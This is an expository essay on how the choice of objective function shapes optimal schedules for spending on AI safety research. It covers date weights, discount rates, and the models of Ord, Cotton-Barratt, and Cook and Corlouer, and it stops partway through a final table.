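# Choosing the objective function in models of when to do AI safety research

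## The scheduling problem and its vocabulary

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Its funders and researchers have limited money and working hours, and they do not know when those systems will exist. The scheduling problem is how they should spread their effort over the years before that date.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for AI safety research. If it spends everything this year, the results will be ready if AI arrives in year three, but it will have nothing left if AI is still twenty years away. If it instead invests the money at a real return of 5%, it will have about $265 million after twenty years, and researchers will know much more about the problem by then. But if AI arrives in year three, the foundation will have funded no safety research. Formal models are used to find the best schedule between these extremes, given a set of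 forecasts and assumptions. A schedule is a level of effort for every year, and a front-loaded schedule puts more of that effort in the early years.

### Ord's essay on the timing of labour

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2014), is an early and influential treatment of the problem that uses no equations. It discusses when people should do different kinds of work to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its main example is AI.

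Ord's essay gives one reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to address it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that AI was not the most important risk, that this was the wrong part of the AI problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of labour is therefore worth more the later it comes.

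Other things are not equal, and Ord lists four effects that pull the other way:

- Course setting. A community heading in the wrong direction gains more from a correction the sooner it makes one.
- Self-improvement. Training, better organisation and political influence pay off over all the years that remain, so it makes sense to acquire them first.
- Growth. Money invested at a few percent buys about twice as much labour two or three decades later, and an hour spent recruiting people early on could yield a hundred hours of later work.
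- Serial depth. Some research has to go through a long succession of stages, and extra people cannot do stage five before stage four exists. Ord is least sure of this one, since the examples from business suggest lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord advises doing each kind of work at the time that suits it. Building general-purpose resources such as money, influence and committed people should come first, because these resources are flexible and so hardly affected by nearsightedness. Direct research on a specific risk should mostly come later. Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Ord found these orders of magnitude plausible but did not base them on data.

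The argument also depends on the risk being far off. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. Shorter forecasts weaken the case for delay on Ord's own reasoning, because nearsightedness matters less and growth has less time to compound.

Ord allowed some exceptions, because early research can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject and give a movement something to gather around. In 2014, readers on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, made a stronger version of the last point. They argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, whereas talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord accepted a further reason for early direct work in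 a closing addendum. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each extra hour counts for more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turned this reason into explicit models.

Ord's essay does not state what all this labour is supposed to maximise. Ord writes of the value of labour and of helping the overall effort to reduce risk, and at one point compares the amount of existential risk in this century with the amount in the next. The natural reading is that removing a percentage point of risk in 2150 is worth as much as removing one in 2040. Ord gives no argument for that, and a reader who cares mainly about people alive today would reject it. The omission does little harm when the conclusion is "more of this now, more of that later", but the quantitative models Ord asks for at the end would need a stated objective to produce a number for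 each year.

### The parts of a model

Models of this kind have five parts.

The control is the quantity the decision-maker sets each year, usually spending. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), it is how an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Labour can also be the control, but working hours can't be stored for later years. A community can save labour only by using some of it to recruit and train people. This analogy with saving money comes up in the discussion under *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an EA Forum essay with a simple spending model.

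Stocks are quantities that carry over from one year to the next. Money is one. If M is the money left, r the rate of return and x the yearly spending, then M changes at the rate

dM/dt = rM − x.

The other is the knowledge stock R(t), the useful safety research accumulated by date t. Spending raises it at a rate f(x), and modellers usually assume diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending less than doubles the research added that year. This assumption alone is a reason not to do all the research in a single year. Some models also let the stock decay, because research on today's systems may not be useful for their successors.

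It is hard to choose a unit for R. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives. An increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the danger from a model of given capability advancing at a given pace. The definition is clear, but as Gan says, nobody has measured how much knowledge, in these units, a month of safety research produces, and other models have the same problem.

The arrival date is the uncertain date when advanced AI arrives and by which safety work must be ready. Writers variously call the event artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI or superintelligence, and they set different thresholds for it. The deadline is what matters for scheduling. Replying to readers of the 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord explained that the main purpose of forecasting the arrival date is to know by when one's work must have had its effect.

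A model represents the forecast as an arrival density p(t), where the area under the curve between any two dates is the probability that AI arrives between them. The 59 people who answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* in February 2026 gave median dates of 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Its respondents had come to a summit on existential risk, so they probably lean towards early dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

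A median is a poor summary of a curve like that. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose distribution Ord reproduces, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. Two forecasts with the same median can differ greatly over the next five years, and a schedule depends on that difference.

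The success function Q(R) is the probability that the transition goes safely if AI arrives when the knowledge stock is R. One way to derive it is to assume that safety requires a fixed but unknown amount of research. Q(R) is then the probability that the required amount is at most R. For example, if we think there is an even chance that 1,000 researcher-years would be enough, Q(1,000) is 0.5. Q rises towards 1 as R grows, and it rises fastest over the range where the required amount is most likely to lie. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses an S-shaped curve of this sort.

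The last part of the model is the objective, a rule that assigns each complete schedule a single number so that schedules can be compared. The optimal schedule is the one with the highest number. The objective represents what the decision-maker wants, while the other parts of the model are claims about how the world works, which evidence can in principle correct, even if little is available now.

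### Hazard rates and survival

In these models, AI can arrive in any year. So can some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which would make the preparations pointless if it came first. The same mathematics describes both events.

The hazard rate of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that catastrophes other than the AI transition have a hazard rate of 2% a year. This rate is the background risk, δ, and the figure is only for illustration. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that no such catastrophe has struck by date t. With a constant hazard rate,

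S(t) = e^(−δt),

and after 30 years S = e^(−0.02 × 30) = e^(−0.6), or about 55%. Multiplying 0.98 by itself thirty times gives nearly the same answer. Subtracting 2 points thirty times would give 40%, which is too low, because each year's 2% applies only to the worlds that are still intact. If the hazard rate varies, one adds it up over the period and puts the total in the exponent.

People often confuse the hazard rate of AI's arrival with the arrival density. The density at a date equals the hazard rate at that date multiplied by the probability that AI has not yet arrived. If the hazard rate is a constant 5% per year, the probability that AI arrives in the first year is about 4.9%, and the probability that it arrives in the twenty-first is about 1.8%. The second probability is lower because AI will probably have arrived by the end of year twenty.

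Ord makes this kind of calculation for writing a book. A book needs about five years to have real impact, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes within five years, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A constant arrival hazard of about 4.5% a year would also give 80%.

### Three objectives

One possible objective is the probability that the transition goes safely, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AI. Another is the expected value of what follows, which multiplies the chance of a safe transition at each date by how good the world after it would be, then sums the results, weighted by how likely each date is. A third is survival-weighted welfare, which sums welfare over time, weighting each moment by the probability of being alive then.

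The phrase "being alive" does not specify who is meant. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) includes a purely selfish version, in which a person faces an individual risk of death and a risk of human extinction. The two rates add up to a single discount on later consumption, so a selfish person has no reason to distinguish them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats the question of who counts as a choice of evaluative standard. A person-affecting standard counts the interests of people who already exist, and an impersonal one also counts those of all possible future generations.

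A made-up case shows how much can hang on this. AI will arrive either in year 10 or in year 40, with even odds. A funder can spend a budget now or invest it and spend it later, and everyone agrees on what each plan would add to the chance of a safe transition, in percentage points:

| Plan | If AI arrives in year 10 | If AI arrives in year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend early | 10 | 4 |
| Invest and spend late | 2 | 14 |

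Ana wants the highest probability of a safe transition. Early spending adds 7 points on average and late spending adds 8, so Ana prefers to wait. Ben cares about people who are alive today. Bostrom puts their average remaining life expectancy at roughly 40 years. To allow roughly for deaths, Ben counts success in year 40 as worth half as much as success in year 10. Early spending now scores 6 and late spending 4.5, so Ben prefers to spend early. Carla wants the best expected future and thinks that civilisation will have twice as much to lose in year 40 as in year 10. For Carla, early spending scores 9 and late spending 15, so Carla prefers waiting much more strongly than Ana does.

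Ana, Ben and Carla agree on every forecast and on what research can do. They differ in the date weight w(t), which is how much success at date t counts after accounting for both the probability of arrival at that date and the value of success then. Ana's weights for the two dates are 0.5 and 0.5, Ben's are 0.5 and 0.25, and Carla's are 0.5 and 1.

Real disputes mix the two sorts of disagreement. One writer, replying to *Broad Timelines*, argued that most people should concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early, partly because those scenarios are riskier and the same effort makes more difference in them. The writer was sympathetic to a counterargument but did not accept it. It held that a large share of the work should perhaps go into "better futures", meaning how good the future is if humanity survives, and that this work might achieve more if AI comes late. Someone who accepted both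 claims would shift effort towards later arrival dates without changing their forecast of when AI will arrive.

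## How the payoff sets the schedule

In the two-date case, Ana, Ben and Carla needed only two weights each. A real forecast includes many possible arrival dates for AI, so the weights become a curve. For a large family of objectives, the decision-maker's values affect the schedule only through that curve. The derivation below is original, but its steps are standard in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a path over time to maximize some total.

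### The date weight

Suppose AI arrives at date t. Let Vs(t) be the value of what follows if the transition goes safely, and Vf(t) the value if it fails. Success has probability Q(R(t)), so the expected terminal payoff, meaning the value a model assigns to the situation at the moment AI arrives, is

Q(R(t)) Vs(t) + (1 − Q(R(t))) Vf(t).

The funder collects this payoff only if no other catastrophe has struck by then, which has probability S(t). A funder with pure time preference, who gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, also shrinks it by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the yearly rate. If other catastrophes strike independently of AI's arrival, the objective over all possible arrival dates is

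J = ∫ p(t) S(t) e^(−ρt) [Q(R(t)) Vs(t) + (1 − Q(R(t))) Vf(t)] dt.

The bracket equals Vf(t) + Q(R(t)) (Vs(t) − Vf(t)), so the integral splits in two:

J = constant + ∫ w(t) Q(R(t)) dt,

w(t) = p(t) S(t) e^(−ρt) (Vs(t) − Vf(t)).

The constant is what the funder would get if every transition failed. No spending decision affects it, so it drops out of any comparison between schedules. The comparison then depends only on the success function, summed over arrival dates with the date weight w(t). Choosing an objective from this family therefore means choosing how much weight to give each arrival date.

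We can also read the date weight as a distorted forecast. If we scale w(t) to sum to 1, maximising J is the same as maximising the probability of a safe transition with w(t) in place of the arrival density. Ben's weights of 0.5 and 0.25 become two-thirds and one-third, so he should spend exactly like someone who cares only about the probability of a safe transition and thinks arrival is twice as likely in year 10 as in year 40.

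Often a single number can describe the distortion. If the background risk δ is constant and the value at stake, Vs − Vf, grows at a constant rate g, then w(t) is proportional to

p(t) e^(−dt), with d = ρ + δ − g.

This d is the effective discount rate. Cook and Corlouer maximise an objective of this form, with a best guess of 2% for d and a range of 0.5% to 5%. Ben's weighting halves the value of success over the 30 years between the two dates, so Ben's d is about 2.3% a year. Carla's weighting doubles it, so Carla's d is about −2.3%.

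Uncertainty about the arrival date also acts as a discount. With a constant arrival hazard h, the arrival density is h e^(−ht), and the date weight falls at the rate h + d. Andrews and Vladimirsky (2013) show in *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* that a problem with a constant hazard of ending is equivalent to one that never ends and has the hazard as its discount rate. They minimise costs rather than maximise a chance of success, but the algebra is the same.

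### What leaves the schedule alone

Multiplying w(t) by the same positive number at every date can't change which schedule is best. Suppose one funder thinks a safe transition would secure ten billion future lives and another thinks ten trillion. If they agree on everything else, they should spread a given budget over the years the same way. The size of the stakes does matter for the earlier decision of how much money to give to AI safety rather than to other causes.

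The same reasoning applies if AI might never arrive. If one person puts 30% on "never" and a colleague is certain that AI will arrive, but they agree about the relative odds of all the dates, the first person's arrival density is 0.7 times the colleague's. Their best schedules are identical, as long as neither has another use for the money.

Raising Vs and Vf by the same amount changes only the constant, so a funder who values success at 100 and failure at 0 should choose the same schedule as one who values them at 160 and 60. Raising only the value of failure, from 0 to 60 at every date, cuts each date's weight to 40% of what it was, which also leaves the schedule unchanged. The schedule would change if failure were a total loss in 2030 but only a partial one in 2050, because later dates would lose weight and effort would shift earlier.

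Replacing Q with a + bQ, where b is positive, has no effect either, as Cook and Corlouer note for the success probability. A curved transformation, such as squaring Q, can have an effect because it changes the value of the first unit of research relative to the hundredth.

If five years pass without AI and nobody learns anything else, the rest of the funder's original plan is still the best plan. The funder should rule out the past dates and raise the probability of the remaining ones, but Bayes' rule raises them all by the same factor. Survival and exponential discounting also multiply the remaining payoffs by common factors, which don't change how the plans rank.

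That result conflicts with some practical advice. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* describes a rule for a donor whose money will be worthless after AI arrives. If AI were certain to arrive in five years, the donor would give 20% of the starting fund each year, and if in ten years, 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, the donor splits the fund equally between the two schedules, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five. If the median arrival date is seven years away, the donor starts by giving around 20%. The essay recommends recalculating before every donation, because the forecast changes as time passes without AI arriving.

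But applying the rule again after one year in the two-date case gives a different spending rate. The odds are still even, and 85% of the fund is left. Spending half of that over four years and half over nine comes to 15.3% of the original fund a year, not 15%. The plan has changed without any relevant news, which could not happen if it were the unique best schedule under an objective of the kind above. The rule may still be a sensible rough guide for one donor. News that changes the relative odds of the dates, such as a surprising jump in AI capabilities, is a good reason to recalculate under any of these objectives.

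### What breaks the result

The split into a constant and a weighted sum requires the funder's schedule to affect J only through Q. This condition can fail in several ways.

Research might affect how good a successful outcome is, as well as how likely it is. Cook and Corlouer list this among the limits of their model, which has no outcomes between success and failure. They suggest letting the value of AI depend on both the arrival date and how prepared people are, so that the model could represent near misses. If research improves outcomes in the same proportion at every date, one can keep the date weights and replace Q with a function that covers both effects. But if it improves the quality of a late transition more than that of an early one, no single set of date weights works, because the value of each date depends on how much research exists by then.

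If the funder can also reduce the background risk, S(t) depends on the schedule, and the value of failure, which had dropped out of the problem, matters again. Suppose that Q is 50%, survival is close to certain, success is worth 100, and failure and another catastrophe are each worth 0. Raising Q by one percentage point adds 1 to the objective, while raising survival by one point adds 0.5. If failure is worth 60 instead, the same increases add 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. A funder choosing between AI safety and, say, pandemic prevention therefore needs to know how bad a failed transition would be, even though a funder who only schedules AI safety work may not.

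Economists have found a similar split in the management of natural resources. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) discusses a fishery whose stock could collapse. When the risk is outside the manager's control, it works exactly like a higher discount rate. The manager has less reason to leave fish in the sea, so should catch more now. When a larger stock makes collapse less likely, the manager also has a reason to catch less, and the overall effect could go either way. So a funder who can influence background risk should not simply add it to d.

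The objective J gives no value to money left over when AI arrives, which makes sense if money will be useless by then or if the funder has earmarked it for safety research. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* instead gives survivors utility equal to the logarithm of the remaining capital, and nobody gets any utility if humanity goes extinct. Saving therefore has a second benefit in that model, and the optimal spending rate doesn't go above 5% a year, even with a median arrival date only a decade away. An earlier draft of the same model gave leftover money no value, and its optimal schedules spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, and under some conditions all of it at once. In both versions, shorter timelines led to faster spending, but the level of spending depended heavily on whether leftover money had value.

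Welfare before AI arrives belongs in the objective only if the schedule affects it. For example, if a foundation takes its safety grants out of its malaria budget, its objective needs a term for the people the malaria money would have helped. Each year of that welfare should be weighted by the probability that AI has not yet arrived, rather than by the arrival density, because the year counts if AI arrives at any later time.

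Finally, the arrival density p(t) can depend on the decision. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) studies the same three-way division of computing power as Gan's model. In its main scenario, development takes 18 months, and halving capability research delays completion by 4.1 months. When safety research takes computing power from capability research, it adds to the knowledge stock and postpones the date by which that knowledge must be ready. A fixed p(t) can't represent this delay.

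### The conditions for the best schedule

This section again assumes that the split holds and that there is a fixed pot of money with no other use. As before, r is the rate of return, x is spending and f(x) is the rate at which spending adds to knowledge. The best schedule follows from comparing what a dollar and a unit of knowledge are worth at each date. Economists call these the shadow values of money and knowledge, and in optimal control they are also called costates. The shadow value of a stock is how much one more unit of it adds to the objective from that date on.

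Start with knowledge. One more unit of research at date t is still there at every later date s. If AI arrives at s, the extra unit raises the chance of success by Q′(R(s)), the slope of the success function at that point. The shadow value of knowledge is therefore the sum of these gains from t onward:

k(t) = ∫ w(s) Q′(R(s)) ds, for s from t to infinity.

Work done in 2030 helps whether AI arrives in 2031 or 2050, while work done in 2040 helps only if it arrives in 2050. So k(t) can only fall over time, and the year AI is most likely to arrive need not be the year to spend most. How much k(t) falls depends on values, as Ana, Ben and Carla again show. If each unit of research adds the same amount to Q, a result ready in year 20 is worth half as much to Ana as one ready in year 5, because it has missed one of two equally weighted dates. It is worth a third as much to Ben and two-thirds as much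 to Carla.

Now take money. A dollar today can become e^(rt) dollars at date t, so a dollar that the funder receives at t must be worth e^(−rt) as much as a dollar today:

m(t) = m(0) e^(−rt).

The shadow value of money falls at the rate r. (If leftover money had value at arrival, it would fall faster than that.)

A dollar spent at t buys f′(x(t)) units of research, where f′ is the extra research from the last dollar. On the best schedule, at any date with some spending, the value of that research equals the value of the dollar:

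f′(x(t)) k(t) = m(t).

If the left side were larger than the right at some date, the funder could do better by moving money to that date from another one, and if it were smaller, by moving money away. With diminishing returns, spending more at a date lowers f′, which makes the two sides equal again.

The schedule must also meet conditions at the start and end of the horizon. The funder starts with given stocks of money and knowledge and plans to have no money left at the end, when extra knowledge has no use. Cook and Corlouer solve a larger version of the same system numerically, with influence over AI developers as a third stock. The costate equations in their appendix lack a minus sign and, as printed, would make money more valuable over time.

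### A worked example

Four assumptions make the system solvable by hand. Research accumulates at the rate f(x) = x^η, where η is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly returns diminish. Each unit of research adds the same amount to Q. The arrival hazard h and the effective discount rate d are constant.

The date weight is then proportional to e^(−(h+d)t), and so is the shadow value of knowledge. The extra research from the last dollar is ηx^(η−1). Putting these into the balance condition gives

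x(t)^(η−1) × e^(−(h+d)t) ∝ e^(−rt),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Solving for x shows that spending grows at the constant rate

(r − h − d) / (1 − η).

It rises over time if the return on money exceeds h + d, and falls if it doesn't. The level follows from the budget. The discounted cost of all future spending must equal the money available, which fixes the share of remaining capital that the funder spends each year:

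(h + d − ηr) / (1 − η).

For illustration, take a 9% return, a 5% arrival hazard, which puts the median arrival date about 14 years away, and η = 0.3. The value of η is Cook and Corlouer's guess for research, which means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research that year. Their guess for the long-run return, based on the history of the American stock market, is 8.5%. A funder with $100 million would then spend at these yearly rates, provided AI has not arrived:

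| Effective discount rate d | Share of capital spent per year | Growth of spending per year | Spending now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | +5.7% | $3.3m | $5.8m | $10.3m |
| 2% | 6.1% | +2.9% | $6.1m | $8.2m | $10.9m |
| 5% | 10.4% | −1.4% | $10.4m | $9.0m | $7.8m |

Every row uses the same forecast and technology. Raising d from 0% to 5% triples spending today, and the schedule switches from rising to falling at d = 4%. Cook and Corlouer also found that a higher discount rate raises present spending in their full model.

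The arrival hazard and the discount rate enter both formulas only as the sum h + d. A funder with a 5% hazard and a 2% discount rate should therefore spend exactly like one with a 7% hazard and no discounting, even though the median arrival date is about 14 years away for the first and 10 for the second. A fairly ordinary disagreement about values, such as this 2-point difference in discount rates, can affect the schedule as much as a four-year disagreement about the forecast.

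Carla's case is at the limit of where the formula works. With d at −2.3%, the share of capital spent is almost exactly zero. If the value at stake grew any faster, h + d would be less than ηr, and there would be no best schedule, because the funder could always do better by waiting a little longer. With no discounting, the same thing happens if the arrival hazard is below 2.7%, which corresponds to a median of about 26 years or more. The problem comes from assuming that each unit of research adds the same amount to Q. Q is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the gains from a larger fund would eventually run out.

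The formula is closely related to a rule for spending a charitable endowment that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* uses this rule in a formulation it credits to Philip Trammell. Ramsey's rule gives the same two expressions if we set its discount rate to h + d and its elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly extra spending loses value, to 1 − η. They match because, when Q is a straight line, research done in one year doesn't affect the value of research done in another, so the funder faces the same problem as someone who gets a separate benefit from each year's spending.

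If the knowledge stock decays at a constant rate, say 3% a year, that doesn't favour waiting in this example. The arrival hazard is constant, so the expected wait until AI arrives is the same whenever the work is done, and research from every year loses the same fraction of its value on average. Decay therefore lowers the shadow value of knowledge by the same factor in every year and leaves the schedule unchanged. It would affect the schedule if the hazard were expected to rise, because early work would then have longer to go stale before it was needed.

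### When the success function is S-shaped

In the example, the fund spends a constant share of its capital, whatever its size, because Q is a straight line. If Q were S-shaped, with its steepest part in the middle, the share to spend now would depend on the size of the fund.

If research is useful only above a threshold, two funders with the same values and forecasts can have very different best schedules because their budgets differ. Suppose, as an extreme case, that safety requires exactly 100 units of research, that less is useless, and that a unit costs $1 million however fast the work goes. A funder with $100 million should buy all 100 units today. A funder with $50 million can't reach the threshold today, so it should spend nothing until its money has doubled, which takes just under eight years at 9% a year, and then buy all 100 units. With a 5% annual arrival hazard, there is a 68%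 chance that AI will not have arrived before then.

Cook and Corlouer found a milder version of this with their smoother curve. Their standard case starts with $4 billion. With ten times as much, the optimal spending rate is much higher, because the funder can head straight for the steep part of the curve. With a tenth as much, the funder saves to reach it later.

The control conditions are also less reliable here. If Q and f both have constant or diminishing returns, any schedule that meets all the conditions is optimal. With an S-shaped Q, a schedule can meet them all and still be worse than a very different schedule that also meets them. Cook and Corlouer use further optimisation to escape local maxima, but they warn that their methods do not always find the global maximum.

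Two or more schedules can even tie for best. In optimal control, a Skiba point is a starting position from which several paths are equally good but lead to different long-run states. *Infinite time horizon spatially distributed optimal control problems with pde2path* (2019) shows how to find one numerically, by computing the best path to each long-run state and varying the starting position until the paths have equal value. A safety funder could face a similar tie between spending quickly to be ready for an early arrival and saving up to be ready for a late one. Near such a point, a slight change in d can switch the best schedule from one plan to the other, whereas in the straight-line example the same change would move spending only slightly.

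## Maximising the probability of a safe transition

Ana's objective, the probability that the transition goes safely, is the simplest one a scheduling model can have. A safe transition counts the same whenever it happens, so the date weight is the probability that AI arrives at that date and that no other catastrophe has come first. Apart from the cost of research, the schedule then depends only on the forecast and the success function. The success function matters a great deal, as two models show, one with a logarithmic curve and one with an S-shaped curve.

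### Preparing for early or late arrival

Writing in 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for two scenarios. In the early scenario, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in the late one it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on either is

value = (probability of facing the problem) × (marginal chance that the work solves it).

The second factor requires a success function. Nobody knew whether AI safety would take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. If every order of magnitude in that range is about equally likely, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, so going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 raises it as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. One more researcher-year then raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/E, where E is all the work anyone will do on the problem before the deadline.

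Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios needed for the comparison. Eight people estimated the first and five estimated each of the others.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
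| Work done so far, late to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. The early scenario's advantage is then 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable because so few people would have time to work on it, even though the typical respondent thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

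In the second model, work leads to more work. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, so raising the amount done so far by 1% also raises the amount done by the deadline by 1%, whenever the deadline falls. With a logarithmic success function, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success at any date. The value of a unit of work therefore depends on the percentage it adds to the work already done, and not on total future effort. Work aimed at early arrival was about two-thirds as valuable (0.22 × 3 = 0.66).

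Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value, with a weak case for doing more work on early arrival, and suspected that people avoid this work because it will most likely look like a waste of time afterwards.

The estimates can't support much more than that. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. If the value of extra work fell with the square root of total effort, the factor of 10 would shrink to 3.2, and extra work would be worth almost the same in both scenarios. With no diminishing returns, early work would be worth a third as much as late work.

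### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer use a full forecast instead of two scenarios and calculate how much to spend in each year. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers, which can mean anything from personal contacts to legislation. With their best guesses for the constants, and money counted in millions of dollars, the three stocks change as follows:

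dM/dt = r(t)M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c(t) × I^0.3 × x_I^0.2 − 0.25I

Here x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. The funder's money starts at $4 billion and grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. Research loses 3% of its value a year as the field moves on. Influence decays much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the developers the funder knows may fall behind others. Having some influence makes it cheaper to get more, but competition, represented by c(t), makes it more expensive. The guess is that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2% as much.

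Research and influence combine into a single quantity called preparedness, Z:

Z = [γR^a + (1 − γ)I^a]^(1/a)

The constant γ sets the relative importance of research and influence, and a sets how well one can replace the other. If a is 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. If a is very negative, whichever is scarcer (after weighting) limits preparedness. Cook and Corlouer set a to 0.3 because they see the problem as mainly technical but think nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

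Preparedness takes the place of R in the success function, which is a logistic curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(Z − Z₀)))

Z₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve. (The appendix to their essay omits the "1 /", which would make the probability greater than 1.) The objective is Q averaged over the possible arrival dates, with a small yearly discount, mostly to account for other catastrophes.

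The best schedule must satisfy six linked differential equations, one for each stock and one for each shadow value. Some conditions apply at the start of the horizon and others at the end, so one can't simply calculate the schedule forwards from today. Cook and Corlouer use a standard numerical solver, which starts with a guess at the whole path and adjusts it until it satisfies the equations and the conditions at both ends.

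The full model has about 40 inputs. Cook chose the values, and admits to having thought about some of them for only five minutes.

### Nine cases

The main results combine three forecasts of AI's arrival, with median dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, the chance of success would have been 25% if AI had arrived in 2022, and the steepness is 0.2. The corresponding values are 10% and 0.1 in the medium case, and 4% and 0.05 in the hard case. Reaching an even chance of success takes about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

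The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show the improvement in the objective over spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence indefinitely.

| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5% to 6.5% (+2%) |

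Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, which was slower than the best schedule in every case. The best schedule was usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the growth on capital.

These improvements are proportional, so a 15% improvement on a 30% chance of success adds 4.5 percentage points. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the schedule hardly matters. The amount of money can matter more. With the standard inputs, the objective is 0.317 if the funder starts with $4 billion, 0.219 with half as much and 0.668 with ten times as much. Halving the money therefore lowers the objective by 31%, a larger loss than the 4% rule causes in any of the nine cases.

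Greater difficulty speeds up spending when the median is 2030 and slows it down when the median is later. The likely reason is the S-shaped curve. In the hard case, a unit of preparedness is worth 6.5 times as much at the middle of the curve as at the start, so the funder gains a lot by reaching the middle. If AI will probably arrive within eight years, the funder can get close to the middle in time only by spending very fast. With twenty years or more, it can let the money grow first.

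Cook and Corlouer also solved a second model, in which early spending does much less well. The funder has a stock of capacity, which includes money, skilled people and trust, and uses it up on direct work that soon loses its value, such as adding safety features to current systems. In the main model, early research is valuable because it lasts. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best schedule in the second model uses 5% to 10% of capacity a year. With later medians, it uses up to about 3% a year, and use peaks after the most likely arrival date because capacity is still growing faster than the arrival density is falling.

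### Warnings and uncertain inputs

The nine cases assume that AI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows that AI is imminent and can spend some of its remaining money. The objective rises by 36% if the funder can spend 10% of that money over six months, and by 56% if it can spend 20% over a year.

These figures deserve little weight. Cook later agreed with the economist Philip Trammell that the fire alarm was "subtly problematic", and had not computed corrected results. The problem is that the alarm's effect depends on the unit in which the model counts money. Research grows with spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Spending $100 million a year therefore buys about three times as much research before the alarm as after it if the model counts in millions of dollars, but a hundred times as much if it counts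 in dollars.

In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws nearly all the inputs at random many times, to find a simple rule that does well on average. The best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% of capital a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards.

That recommendation is much more modest than those from most of the nine cases. The 4% rule, which did so badly in some of them, falls just inside the best range for a fixed rate. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, since a fixed rate also has to suit all the later decades. The simulation also used few samples and allowed some spending after a fire alarm. Cook expected the best rates to be higher without that feature, although in the main model adding an alarm had raised spending. The simulation still supports spending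 more than 3% a year, but it only weakly supports spending 30%.

### How the shape of the curve favours one date

An S-shaped success function can favour preparing for either early or late arrival, even with the same forecast and values. Suppose AI will arrive in year 5 or year 25, with even odds. A funder can buy 20 units of preparedness now, which will last. Or it can invest the money and buy 40 units just before year 25, but then it will have none if AI arrives in year 5. If each unit added the same amount to the chance of success, the two plans would be equally good.

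Now use a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.2, and change only the preparedness needed for an even chance of success:

| Units needed for an even chance | Chance of success, spending now | Chance of success, waiting |
|---|---|---|
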